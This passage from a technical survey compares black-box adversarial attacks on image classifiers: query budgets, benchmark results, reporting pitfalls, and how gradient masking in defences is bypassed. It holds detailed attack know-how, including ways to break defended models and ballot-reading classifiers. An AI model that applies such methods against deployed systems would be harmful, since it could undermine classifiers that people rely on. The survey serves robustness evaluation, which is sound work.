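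This holds only if $b$ is very close to the boundary relative to the size of the random displacements. If its distance from the boundary is two standard deviations of the displacement along $n$, about 98% of the labels agree, and the attacker needs about 55 times as many labels as at the boundary for the same accuracy. Subtracting the average label from each one, as HopSkipJump does, reduces the factor to about 5. More precise binary searches reduce it further but require more queries.

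### HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), alternates between estimating the normal and returning to the boundary:

1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified point and the original to find a boundary point.
2. Estimate the normal there from the labels of random nearby points.
3. Step along the estimate into the misclassified region, halving the step if the label turns out to be correct.
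4. Return to step 1.

Each estimate uses 100 labels at first by default, and this number grows with the square root of the iteration number. A rough direction is enough to shorten a long distance in early iterations, but most of the remaining improvement later depends on estimating the normal more precisely.

QEBA keeps this procedure but draws the random points from a smaller subspace, such as low image frequencies. GeoDA treats the boundary as flat and searches from the original image along the estimated normal. If the cosine between the estimated and true normals is 0.1, this line meets a flat boundary at ten times the shortest distance, no matter how close the previous boundary point was to the original.

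### SurFree and the semicircle

SurFree (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) uses no queries to estimate the normal to the boundary. It picks a random direction $w$ perpendicular to the line from the original $x$ to the boundary point $b$. In the plane containing that line and $w$, it searches along the semicircle whose diameter runs from $x$ to $b$. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to $x$ than $b$ is, so any misclassified point found there improves on $b$.

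A semicircle is a good choice because any angle inscribed in it is a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the line from $x$ to the point where the semicircle crosses the boundary is therefore perpendicular to the boundary's trace in the plane, so that point is the closest boundary point to $x$ in that plane.

Let $D$ be the shortest distance from $x$ to a flat boundary, and let the search reduce the current distance from $r$ to $r'$. With $w$ of length 1, the geometry gives

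$$\left(\frac{D}{r'}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{D}{r}\right)^2 + (n \cdot w)^2 .$$

The left side reaches 1 at the nearest boundary point. While the attack is far from that point, each random direction, including the starting one, adds about $1/d$ on average. Ten directions after the first therefore reduce the distance by a factor of about $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3. Getting within twice the shortest distance takes about $d/4$ directions, each of which may need several queries.

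Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA. SurFree's distortion fell fastest over the first few hundred to a thousand queries, and the attack remained competitive with larger budgets. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative review, describes SurFree's lead over QEBA and GeoDA as most notable up to 750 queries.

### Combining the two

CGBA, the attack by Reza and colleagues, runs SurFree's semicircular search in a better plane. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains that CGBA defines the plane using the estimated normal, whereas SurFree uses a random perpendicular direction. An inaccurate estimate harms CGBA less than GeoDA because CGBA's search keeps its earlier progress and adds whatever the new direction contributes.

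The table gives the median $L_2$ perturbation in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, over 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 6.46 | 3.76 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 4.72 | 3.54 | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 4.42 | 2.65 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 2.55 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

CGBA needed about half as many queries as SurFree to reach the same distortion. The comparison leaves out QEBA, and HopSkipJump searched the full image space while the other three used low frequencies, which partly explains its poor results. The results also start at 1,000 queries, too late to test SurFree's early lead.

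A smaller test on 100 images shows how much CGBA depends on the subspace. Each cell gives SurFree's median distortion, then CGBA's.

| Frequency components | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84,672 | 8.93, 10.49 | 4.79, 4.09 | 1.62, 1.19 |
| 37,632 | 8.44, 7.02 | 4.42, 3.06 | 1.58, 0.96 |
| 9,408 | 9.88, 5.29 | 5.26, 2.42 | 1.71, 0.88 |
| 2,352 | 9.29, 4.72 | 4.86, 2.35 | 1.73, 1.05 |

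With 84,672 components, SurFree was ahead at 1,000 queries and CGBA from 2,500. With fewer components CGBA led throughout, although at 10,000 queries the smallest subspace in the table had begun to hold it back. (SurFree's figures for 37,632 components match the 1,000-image test exactly, so they may come from that test.)

Targeted attacks are harder for CGBA because the region with the target label is narrow and its boundary curves sharply. At 1,000 queries, CGBA's median distortion was 78.99, worse than HopSkipJump's 64.27. Reza and colleagues therefore designed a variant, CGBA-H, which finds a misclassified point on the semicircle and searches from there straight towards the original. AHA, the search-based attack in the next table, uses the history of its queries to choose new random samples.

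| Targeted attack on ResNet-50 | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.76 | 8.23 |
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 11.15 | 7.99 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 5.63 | 4.03 |

AHA almost tied with CGBA-H at 1,000 queries but had twice its distortion at 20,000. Even HopSkipJump caught up with AHA between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, and the same happened on VGG-16. AHA was restricted to a coarse grid, which may explain why it levelled off.

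### How many labels must an estimate use to pay for itself?

*When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* compares GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA. It uses the expected rate at which each attack reduces distortion to derive the minimum number of estimation queries at which CGBA's expected distortion is lower than SurFree's for the same number of queries. The paper also reports MNIST results for CGBA with two schedules for allocating queries to estimation.

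The flat-boundary formula gives a simple threshold of the same kind. Suppose one semicircular search takes $s$ queries. While the attack is far from the nearest boundary point and $q$ is well below $d$, an estimate from $q$ labels adds about as much to $(D/r)^2$ as $2q/\pi$ random directions. The estimate and its search take $q + s$ queries, which would pay for $(q+s)/s$ random directions. Estimating is therefore better if

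$$\frac{2q}{\pi} > \frac{q+s}{s} , \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{s}{(2/\pi)\,s - 1} .$$

Estimating the gradient becomes worthwhile with two labels if a search takes ten queries, and with four labels if it takes three. Below about 1.6 queries per search, it is never worthwhile. The threshold is low because a random search uses $s$ queries on one direction, while each label near the boundary gives some information about a new direction for one query.

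Estimating the gradient helps less as the adversarial example gets closer to the original input. The estimated normal to the decision boundary then points mostly along the line between the two, and only the component perpendicular to that line is useful. With ten queries per search, random directions work better once the distance is within roughly 10% of the shortest possible.

SurFree led for hundreds of queries, although the formula implies it should not have. One reason is that gradient estimators work in large batches. HopSkipJump must collect its first 100 labels before it can use any of them to reduce the distance. With the same number of queries, SurFree could have tried ten directions and cut the distance by more than two thirds. Real estimates are also worse than the formula assumes, because boundaries curve and binary searches are imprecise.

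The formula does not explain the effect of the subspace, because $d$ cancels out. In the test by Reza and colleagues, reducing the number of frequencies helped CGBA a great deal but barely helped SurFree, perhaps because SurFree's random directions already favoured low frequencies.

### A search method from 2025

Decision-based search has improved too. Several attacks look for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and RayS, a search-based attack from 2020, measures the distance in a promising direction by binary search, with about ten queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *ADBA*, observe that the attacker only has to know which of two directions is better. Their untargeted $L_\infty$ attack works as follows:

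1. Start with a direction that raises every input value, at a strength large enough to change the label.
2. Make two new directions by flipping the signs in two neighbouring blocks, one block for each direction.
3. Try both at the current strength. If neither changes the label, keep the old direction and move on to the next blocks.
4. If exactly one changes the label, adopt it.
5. If both do, try them at a lower strength, and adjust it up or down until only one succeeds.
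6. Halve the blocks after each full pass, and stop when the strength falls to $\varepsilon$.

The best strength to try is the median of the distances at which such directions reach the boundary. Each direction then succeeds with probability one half, so if the two are independent, exactly one succeeds half the time. Getting exactly one success therefore takes two trials on average, or four queries. ADBA-md, the version that uses the median, averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per iteration on six ImageNet networks. That average includes iterations that stopped after two queries because neither direction beat the old one, so it can't be compared directly with the predicted four.

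The next table gives success rates and average queries with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and at most 10,000 queries.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 29.5%, 589 | 12.7%, 1,220 | 18.8%, 997 |
| Sign-OPT | 42.5%, 2,575 | 22.5%, 3,042 | 30.8%, 3,499 |
| RayS | 100%, 470 | 98.8%, 1,244 | 98.8%, 1,005 |
| ADBA-md | 100%, 198 | 99.5%, 686 | 99.7%, 629 |

HopSkipJump's averages must cover only its few successes, since counting failures at the full 10,000 queries would have made them far higher. Sign-OPT estimates the gradient of the distance to the decision boundary from the signs of its directional derivatives. Both searches beat both estimators by a wide margin, but Wang and colleagues did not test SurFree or CGBA. A search still needs many more queries without the scores. Square Attack, which uses them, averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 with the same $\varepsilon$,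 about a ninth of ADBA-md's figure.

Other recent attacks combine the two approaches or use information from other sources. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) estimates the gradient within a subspace spanned by surrogate gradients and random vectors. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses a prior to choose the starting direction and then estimates gradient signs.

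### What the query budget decides

For an attacker who wants the smallest $L_2$ perturbation, search is the safer choice with a few hundred queries, and estimation is better with a few thousand. The crossover point depends on the attack. CGBA outperformed SurFree at 1,000 queries in a small subspace but took up to 2,500 to do so in a large one, while HopSkipJump needed more than 15,000 to match AHA on targeted attacks. With a large budget, it also helps to keep the geometric search and use the estimate to steer it, since GeoDA, which relies on the normal alone, did worse than SurFree at almost every budget.

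The rule doesn't hold for a large $L_\infty$ budget, where search did better than gradient estimation even with 10,000 queries available. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 0.05 gives an $L_2$ length of 19.4, more than three times CGBA's median distortion after 1,000 queries. With a budget this large, a coarse pattern of signs is often enough, and flipping signs in blocks finds one quickly. The accurate normal that estimators spend queries on becomes useful when the attacker has to keep shrinking a perturbation that already works.

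## What do side-by-side tests show?

Most of the query counts so far come from researchers presenting their own attacks, who each used different networks, budgets and images. Only a few groups have run several kinds of gradient-free attack under the same conditions. Their results depend heavily on the set-up, sometimes more than on whether an attack estimates gradients or searches.

### Five attacks on 900 targets

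Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, compared five score-based attacks on normal and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks under $L_\infty$ budgets. For CIFAR-10, they chose ten correctly classified images from each class and attacked each image towards all nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 targeted attacks per budget. For ImageNet, they ran 160 or 200 attacks per budget. They allowed 3,000 queries per attack on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet.

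Square Attack and the block-switching search by Moon and colleagues both search the corners of the allowed region. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, and the Frank-Wolfe attack estimates gradients from random directions. The fifth attack is Ughi and colleagues' adaptation of BOBYQA, a general-purpose solver that fits a simple model to earlier query results and moves to the model's minimum. BOBYQA can fit curved models, but a linear one worked best here, so in effect it estimated a gradient. The solver normally handles at most a few hundred variables, as Royer pointed out when presenting this comparison in March 2026, so Ughi and colleagues ran it on small batches of pixel blocks.

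The table gives success rates for the three strongest attacks.

| Network and budget | Queries | Square Attack | Moon and colleagues | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 1,000 | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, normal, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | 3,000 | 20% | about 13% | about 13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 3,000 | 25% | 29% | 23% |
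| ImageNet, adversarially trained, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 15,000 | 7% | 33% | 24% |

The last row matters most for testing defences. Square Attack was the best attack on the normal ImageNet network at this budget, but it fooled the adversarially trained one in only 7% of attempts. Testing with Square Attack alone would have missed most of the failures that the other search found.

The Frank-Wolfe attack came close to these three only on CIFAR-10 with very small budgets. On the normal ImageNet network with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Square Attack's success rate was 1.66 times that of the Frank-Wolfe attack. GenAttack came last in almost every test.

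This ranking mixes the effect of each optimiser with the effect of its assumptions about images, because Ughi and colleagues ran each attack with its designers' settings. The three leading attacks all change blocks of neighbouring pixels together, while GenAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack, according to Ughi and colleagues, use variations on grouping randomly scattered pixels. Using blocks can by itself save a large share of the queries, so these two attacks might have done better with them.

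A second test removed the blocks and let the three leading attacks change only the 1,000 CIFAR-10 pixels with the highest local contrast, each separately. Moon and colleagues' search did about as well as Square Attack at large perturbation budgets and better at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and BOBYQA overtook both as the budget shrank. In the unrestricted ImageNet test, BOBYQA also had 1.42 times Square Attack's success rate at the smallest budget. Ughi and colleagues attribute this to a linear model being more accurate over short distances, which makes estimated slopes a good guide, whereas a large budget favours bold patterns that may work without any slopes.

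In ImageNet tests by Moon and colleagues, the success rate of NES fell faster than that of their search method as the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ shrank.

### Consensus-based optimisation and NES

Roith and colleagues tested consensus-based optimisation (CBO), the method from which consensus hopping derives. CBO keeps a population of candidates, 50 in most of these tests. At each step, the candidates drift towards the same kind of weighted average as in consensus hopping, with random noise added to each in proportion to its distance from that average.

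CBO needed far fewer queries than NES in targeted CIFAR-10 attacks on a ResNet-50 with 95.3% accuracy. The attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and at most 10,000 queries.

| Method | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 494 | 310 | 0% |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 840 | 645 | 0% |
| Consensus hopping | 1,833 | 1,837 | 0% |
| NES | 1,823 | 1,786 | 0% |

Diagonal CMA-ES learns a separate step size for each input value. Its result depended on how it enforced the perturbation budget. When Roith and colleagues projected each candidate back into the allowed region just before the query, instead of using a formula that always keeps candidates inside it, the average rose to 984 and 0.5% of the attacks failed.

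They also ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, with the same $\varepsilon$, a coarse pixel grid and up to 100,000 queries. Each cell gives the average and median number of queries in successful attacks, then the failure rate.

| Method | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 10,164, 7,651, 1.7% | 5,931, 5,305, 0.8% | 4,662, 4,234, 0.1% |
| CBO | 14,478, 7,800, 3.5% | 6,321, 3,730, 0.9% | 3,591, 2,239, 0.2% |

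Roith and colleagues concluded that CBO loses its advantage on hard targeted attacks. Their figures support this clearly only for Inception v3. On ResNet-50, CBO's average was 7% higher than that of NES, but its median was 30% lower, and on VGG-16 CBO was ahead on both measures. If each failure counts as 100,000 queries, the averages on Inception v3 become about 11,700 for NES and 17,500 for CBO, and the order on the other two networks stays the same. (The averages over all runs that Roith and colleagues print for this test are lower than their failure rates imply.)

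CBO therefore finishes many attacks quickly but gets stuck on the hardest images. A two-dimensional example in the same paper suggests why. The region with the target label lay at the edge of the allowed ball. An average of points inside a ball also lies inside it, so the candidates kept drifting away from the edge. NES, which moves a single point along an estimated gradient, reached the region after more steps.

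Part of CBO's advantage on easy attacks comes from its scattered starting population, because it stops as soon as any candidate fools the model. NES uses 50 queries on samples very close to its current point, then moves and uses one more query to check the result. In untargeted attacks on VGG-16, CBO's median was 10 queries, so at least half of its attacks ended before NES could finish its first step. CBO averaged 140 queries and NES averaged 729. CBO's better search and luckier start both contribute to that difference, but the test can't show how much each contributes.

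The choice of search space mattered even more. When Roith and colleagues built perturbations from slowly varying waves, under an $L_2$ budget of 3, NES fooled ResNet-50 on 92% of ImageNet images, while CBO fooled it on 34%. CBO's success rate rose to 77% when its random noise changed only one wave at a time.

With perturbations made of 50 squares and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, CBO failed on 9.5% of images and NES on 17.2%. When each candidate received new random squares, as in Square Attack, CBO succeeded on every image and averaged 96 queries. Square Attack, which has no population of candidates, needed 73. For these attacks, the type of change proposed mattered more than the rule for combining candidates.

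### Seven population methods with default settings

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared seven population methods on untargeted attacks: a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each method had 500 candidates and at most 500 iterations, so one run could test about 250,000 perturbations. The objective rewarded a low probability for the correct class and penalised larger perturbations.

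The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, followed by the average position of the first success.

| $\varepsilon$ | Penalty weight | Genetic algorithm | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.6%, 1.0 | 2.6%, 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 24.7%, 1.0 | 28.6%, 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 61.0%, 11.2 | 59.7%, 14.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 57.1%, 1.0 | 59.7%, 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 97.4%, 4.2 | 74.0%, 5.4 |

Zarzecki and Arabas describe the position as a number of queries, but it must be a number of iterations. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no penalty, every success of differential evolution came at position 1. If positions were queries, the first random candidate would have fooled the model on more than a quarter of the images, and none of the next 499 would have fooled it on any other image. At about 500 queries per iteration, an average position of 14.9 means roughly 7,500 queries, and the highest average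 in their results, 54, means about 27,000.

Without a penalty, almost every success came in the first iteration, when the candidates were still close to random noise. The genetic algorithm's successful perturbations were also about the size of random noise, with an average root-mean-square change of 0.057, compared with $0.1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.058$ for values drawn uniformly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is more than three times the common 8/255, and at that size random noise was enough for a successful attack on about a quarter of the images. A comparison at this $\varepsilon$ therefore partly measures how many random patterns each method tries at the start.

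It is harder to explain why hundreds of further iterations without a penalty found no new adversarial examples. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty moves the population towards small perturbations that cross the decision boundary. But the penalty rewards only small size, and a search that just lowers the correct class's probability should also have found more adversarial examples over time. A fault in how the runs ended or recorded successes could also explain the result.

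At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no method fooled the CIFAR-10 network on more than 5.2% of images, whatever the penalty, and none fooled the ImageNet network at all. The methods are probably the cause, because other attacks succeed at this $\varepsilon$. PGD fooled a different ImageNet network on nearly every image, and the search by Moon and colleagues fooled it on about four-fifths. The population methods searched all 150,528 values separately, without any prior. Zarzecki and Arabas used a software library's default settings and note that tuning is the next step.

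The samples were also small. Every CIFAR-10 success rate is a multiple of 1/77 and every ImageNet rate a multiple of 1/20, so the tests appear to have used 77 and 20 images. With 20 images, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Results from 1,000 images are much more reliable. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and found that the average results hardly changed between sets, although results for individual images varied widely.

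Zarzecki and Arabas wanted to show that attacks make good test problems for global optimisers, which look for the best of many local optima. They ran a simple local search from up to 1,000 random seeds and took its varied results as proof of many local optima. However, their search raises randomly chosen pixel values until the label changes, then shrinks each change as far as it can. This procedure would end at different perturbations even on a linear loss, depending on which pixels it chose. The PGD restarts by Mądry and colleagues are better evidence that many maxima exist, but those maxima had very similar losses, so a global optimiser has little to gain.

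### A benchmark of 29 query attacks

BlackboxBench covers far more methods, with 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks. In its ImageNet tests on ResNet-50, Square Attack was the best score-based search attack. SignHunter was the best of the score-based attacks that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation and that don't use surrogate models. Attacks that combined queries with surrogate models did better than both.

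When the model returned only labels, every search method tested used fewer queries than any of the gradient estimators in untargeted $L_\infty$ attacks. This agrees with the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier.

Zheng and colleagues also found that two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with most methods. Ughi, Roith, Zarzecki and their co-authors all tested older convolutional designs, so attacks on newer networks would probably need more queries than they reported.

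### How large is the gap to a white-box attack?

None of the three smaller comparisons includes a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues did trace the paths of PGD and NES on a few ImageNet images, in targeted attacks on ResNet-50. PGD's path looped and crossed itself near the decision boundary, while NES's path was smoother but less precise. They measured PGD's progress in iterations and NES's in queries, so the paths don't show how much more computation NES needed.

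Moon and colleagues ran PGD, NES and their own search on the same Inception v3 network with the same budgets, so their results allow a direct estimate. The next table converts these results into forward passes per successful attack. It counts each gradient as three forward passes (the top of the typical range) and each failed query attack as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
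|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 gradient steps | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Moon and colleagues | 870 | 1,560 | 4,440 |
| NES | 4,110 | 5,420 | 14,350 |

The search by Moon and colleagues took about 15 times as much computation as PGD at the largest budget and 74 times as much at the smallest. NES took about 70 times as much as PGD at the largest budget and 240 times as much at the smallest. PGD might have succeeded with fewer than 20 steps, particularly at the larger budgets, so the true gaps may be wider.

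A better gradient-free search nearly closes the gap when $\varepsilon$ is large. Square Attack's published results on Inception v3 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ work out at about 230 queries per success, which is four times the computation of the 20 gradient steps. Its 73 queries on ResNet-50 take about as long to compute as 24 gradients. A test with $\varepsilon$ this large is therefore weak evidence about the value of gradients.

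With enough queries, black-box attacks can also match the success rate of PGD on small images. According to *Back in Black*, Square Attack did about as well as PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Roith and colleagues give accuracy figures for an adversarially trained MNIST network with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Most of the figures come from earlier work.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
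|---|---|---|
| Guided Local Attack | White-box | 88.0% |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 88.25% |
| CBO | Black-box | 88.53% |
| PGD | White-box | 89.62% |
| SignHunter | Black-box | 91.47% |

Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO can beat gradient-based attacks in this case. It beat PGD by 1.1 percentage points, but was allowed up to a million queries per image over five runs. Square Attack was also allowed a million, in 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. Mądry and colleagues had earlier reduced the accuracy of a network trained in the same way to 89.3% with 2,000 gradients per image, which take about as much computation as 6,000 forward passes. CBO's advantage over PGD therefore took well over a hundred times as much computation, on images with only 784 values, and the best white-box attack still did slightly better than CBO.

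### Averages that leave out failures

Researchers often average queries over successful attacks only, as Zheng and colleagues do. An attack that fails on every difficult image can then look very efficient. The table shows this effect in four of Roith and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, each with a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column divides the average queries over all attacks by the success rate.

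| Attack | Success rate | Average, successes | Average, all attacks | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, (1+1) strategy | 4.3% | 32 | 9,571 | 223,000 |
| One pixel, CBO | 7.5% | 1,131 | 9,325 | 124,000 |
| Slow waves, CBO | 19.6% | 1,175 | 8,243 | 42,100 |
| Slow waves, NES | 68.7% | 3,418 | 5,443 | 7,900 |

In the one-pixel test, the (1+1) strategy used nearly twice as many queries as CBO for each adversarial example it found, counting those spent on failed attacks. It appears 35 times faster than CBO if only successful attacks are counted. In the wave test, CBO needed five times as many queries per success as NES, though it appears about three times faster when failures are left out. Roith and colleagues report both averages and warn that averaging over successes alone is misleading when success rates differ.

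When comparing networks, Zheng and colleagues instead divide the average query count for successful attacks by the success rate. This still leaves out the queries used in failed attacks. By this measure, CBO would be only 20% behind NES in the wave test.

Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count also affects how effective a defence looks. Zheng and colleagues report that attacks on adversarially trained networks needed about as many queries as attacks on a normal ResNet-50 but succeeded much less often. These averages cover only the images that were still easy to attack. The failed attacks, which often used every query allowed, are reflected only in the lower success rate. Ughi and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the share of successful attacks at every number of queries, so readers can compare methods at any limit.

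### Weak baselines

A new attack also looks better if its authors compare it with a poor version of an old one. Published results for NES show how much a baseline can vary. On Inception v3 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 10,000 queries, it failed on about a fifth of the images in tests by Ilyas and colleagues and by Moon and colleagues, but on only 1.6% in tests by Roith and colleagues. Roith and colleagues searched a coarse pixel grid and rescaled each estimated gradient by its $L_2$ length, which they found worked better than the $L_\infty$ rescaling in the original attack. With their version, NES needs about 1,530 queries per success instead of 4,110. That is about 26 times as many queries as PGD needs at this budget, instead of about 70 times as many.

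Copying results from another paper avoids reruns but can introduce differences that are hard to explain. Roith and colleagues took their CMA-ES figures for ImageNet from *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*. They note that Qiu, Custode and Iacca got different results with both NES and CMA-ES, and say they could not identify the cause. When they reran SimBA, a search that changes one wave at a time, using the original code, it fooled Inception v3 on 86.9% of images instead of the published 97.8%, possibly because they attacked different images.

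In some tests, the new attack has more information than the baseline. Suya and colleagues found several papers in which the new attack used surrogate models and the attacks it was compared with had none. In one such comparison, ODS-RGF beat Square Attack, but Square Attack won once both used the same surrogates.

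## When is the gradient a poor guide?

A gradient describes how the loss changes over a very short distance. An attack moves much further, so it works only if the loss keeps changing roughly as the gradient predicts. In some models the loss doesn't do this, even though the models are no more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't find them, so a failed gradient attack on such a model is especially weak evidence of robustness.

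### A staircase on a slope

Suppose the loss depends on one input value and rises in steps 0.01 wide and 0.01 high. Over long distances, its average slope is about 1. But its derivative is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it doesn't exist, so an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't move. An attacker who compares the loss at two points estimates a slope that depends on the distance between them.

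| Distance between the points | Measured slope |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 from 90% of starting points, 10 from the rest |
| 0.055 | 0.91 or 1.09, equally often |
| 0.555 | 0.99 or 1.01, equally often |

At every distance in the table, the measured slope averages 1 over random starting points. The derivative averages 0 because all of the rise happens in jumps, which the derivative doesn't measure. Computing the derivative at many nearby points therefore doesn't help.

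A gradient can also point the wrong way. If the loss falls by 0.005 along each step and then jumps up by 0.015 at the end, the overall rate is still 1 but the derivative is −0.5. An attacker following the gradient moves backwards and gets stuck at the edge of a step.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the same effect in a neural network. If the designer adds a final layer that rounds the logits very finely, every gradient becomes zero or undefined, yet finite differences still work. (An attacker with the weights could also just delete the layer.)

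### Saturated losses

Masking can come from the loss function alone. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \nabla z_k .$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $1 - p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. An $L_\infty$ attack uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient wouldn't stop it in exact arithmetic. On a computer, however, rounding can make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves no signs to use. With two classes and ordinary 32-bit numbers, $p_y$ becomes exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, and the other probability becomes exactly 0, as does the gradient, once the lead reaches about 104.

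*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports zero gradients in undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles had a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images tested. A smaller convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the 500 empty ones. On the empty bubbles, its probability for the wrong class averaged about $10^{-21}$, which is still large enough for the computer to store as a nonzero number.

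The usual repair is a better loss. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes none of a classifier's decisions, but it can push the cross-entropy into saturation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio,

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

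where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The constant cancels, so the scale of the logits no longer matters. A two-class model has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted the formula for their ballots.

### Steps that are random or have no derivative

Some defences process the image before classifying it, for instance by JPEG compression or by rounding pixel values. Backpropagating through such a step gives no useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) worked around this by running the model normally in the forward pass and replacing the step with a similar differentiable function in the backward pass. If the step returns almost the same image it received, the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

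Athalye and colleagues tested a defence called thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Under its designers' own attack, which was adapted to these discrete codes, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, and this version kept 80% accuracy under their attack but only 30% under the new one. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at 47%, because the combined version had learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

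Other defences choose a random transformation for each input, such as resizing the image and padding its edges. A gradient computed for one random choice may not suit the next. The attacker can average gradients over many choices, which is called expectation over transformation. The designers of a resizing defence for ImageNet had thought it computationally impossible to attack over more of the possible choices than they did. The defence kept 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, but 0% under an attack that averaged gradients.

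### Jagged surfaces

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of their network keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps at densely spaced points.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near ordinary images and found plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes of at most 0.1% of the input. PGD with 400 steps seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated an average gradient at each of 100 steps, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. This attack reduced accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% on an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one.

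The printed formula for this attack averages backpropagated gradients, which would miss the jumps in a staircase function. The surrounding text describes a black-box attack based on finite differences, which would capture the jumps, so the formula is probably wrong. Either way, the attack used about two million evaluations per image, far more than an attack on a smooth model needs.

Smoothing the loss can also help attacks that don't use gradients. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) averaged the loss over random noise around each point and found that this strengthened both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. When a search compares two candidates on a jagged loss surface, the difference between them may reflect only local irregularities.

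### How masked defences came to light

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attacks at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, mostly with repaired gradient attacks. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) lists signs that a gradient attack is probably failing. One is that a black-box attack does better, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Others are that one gradient step beats many, that random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, and that a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate. With an unlimited perturbation budget, any working attack should succeed every time.

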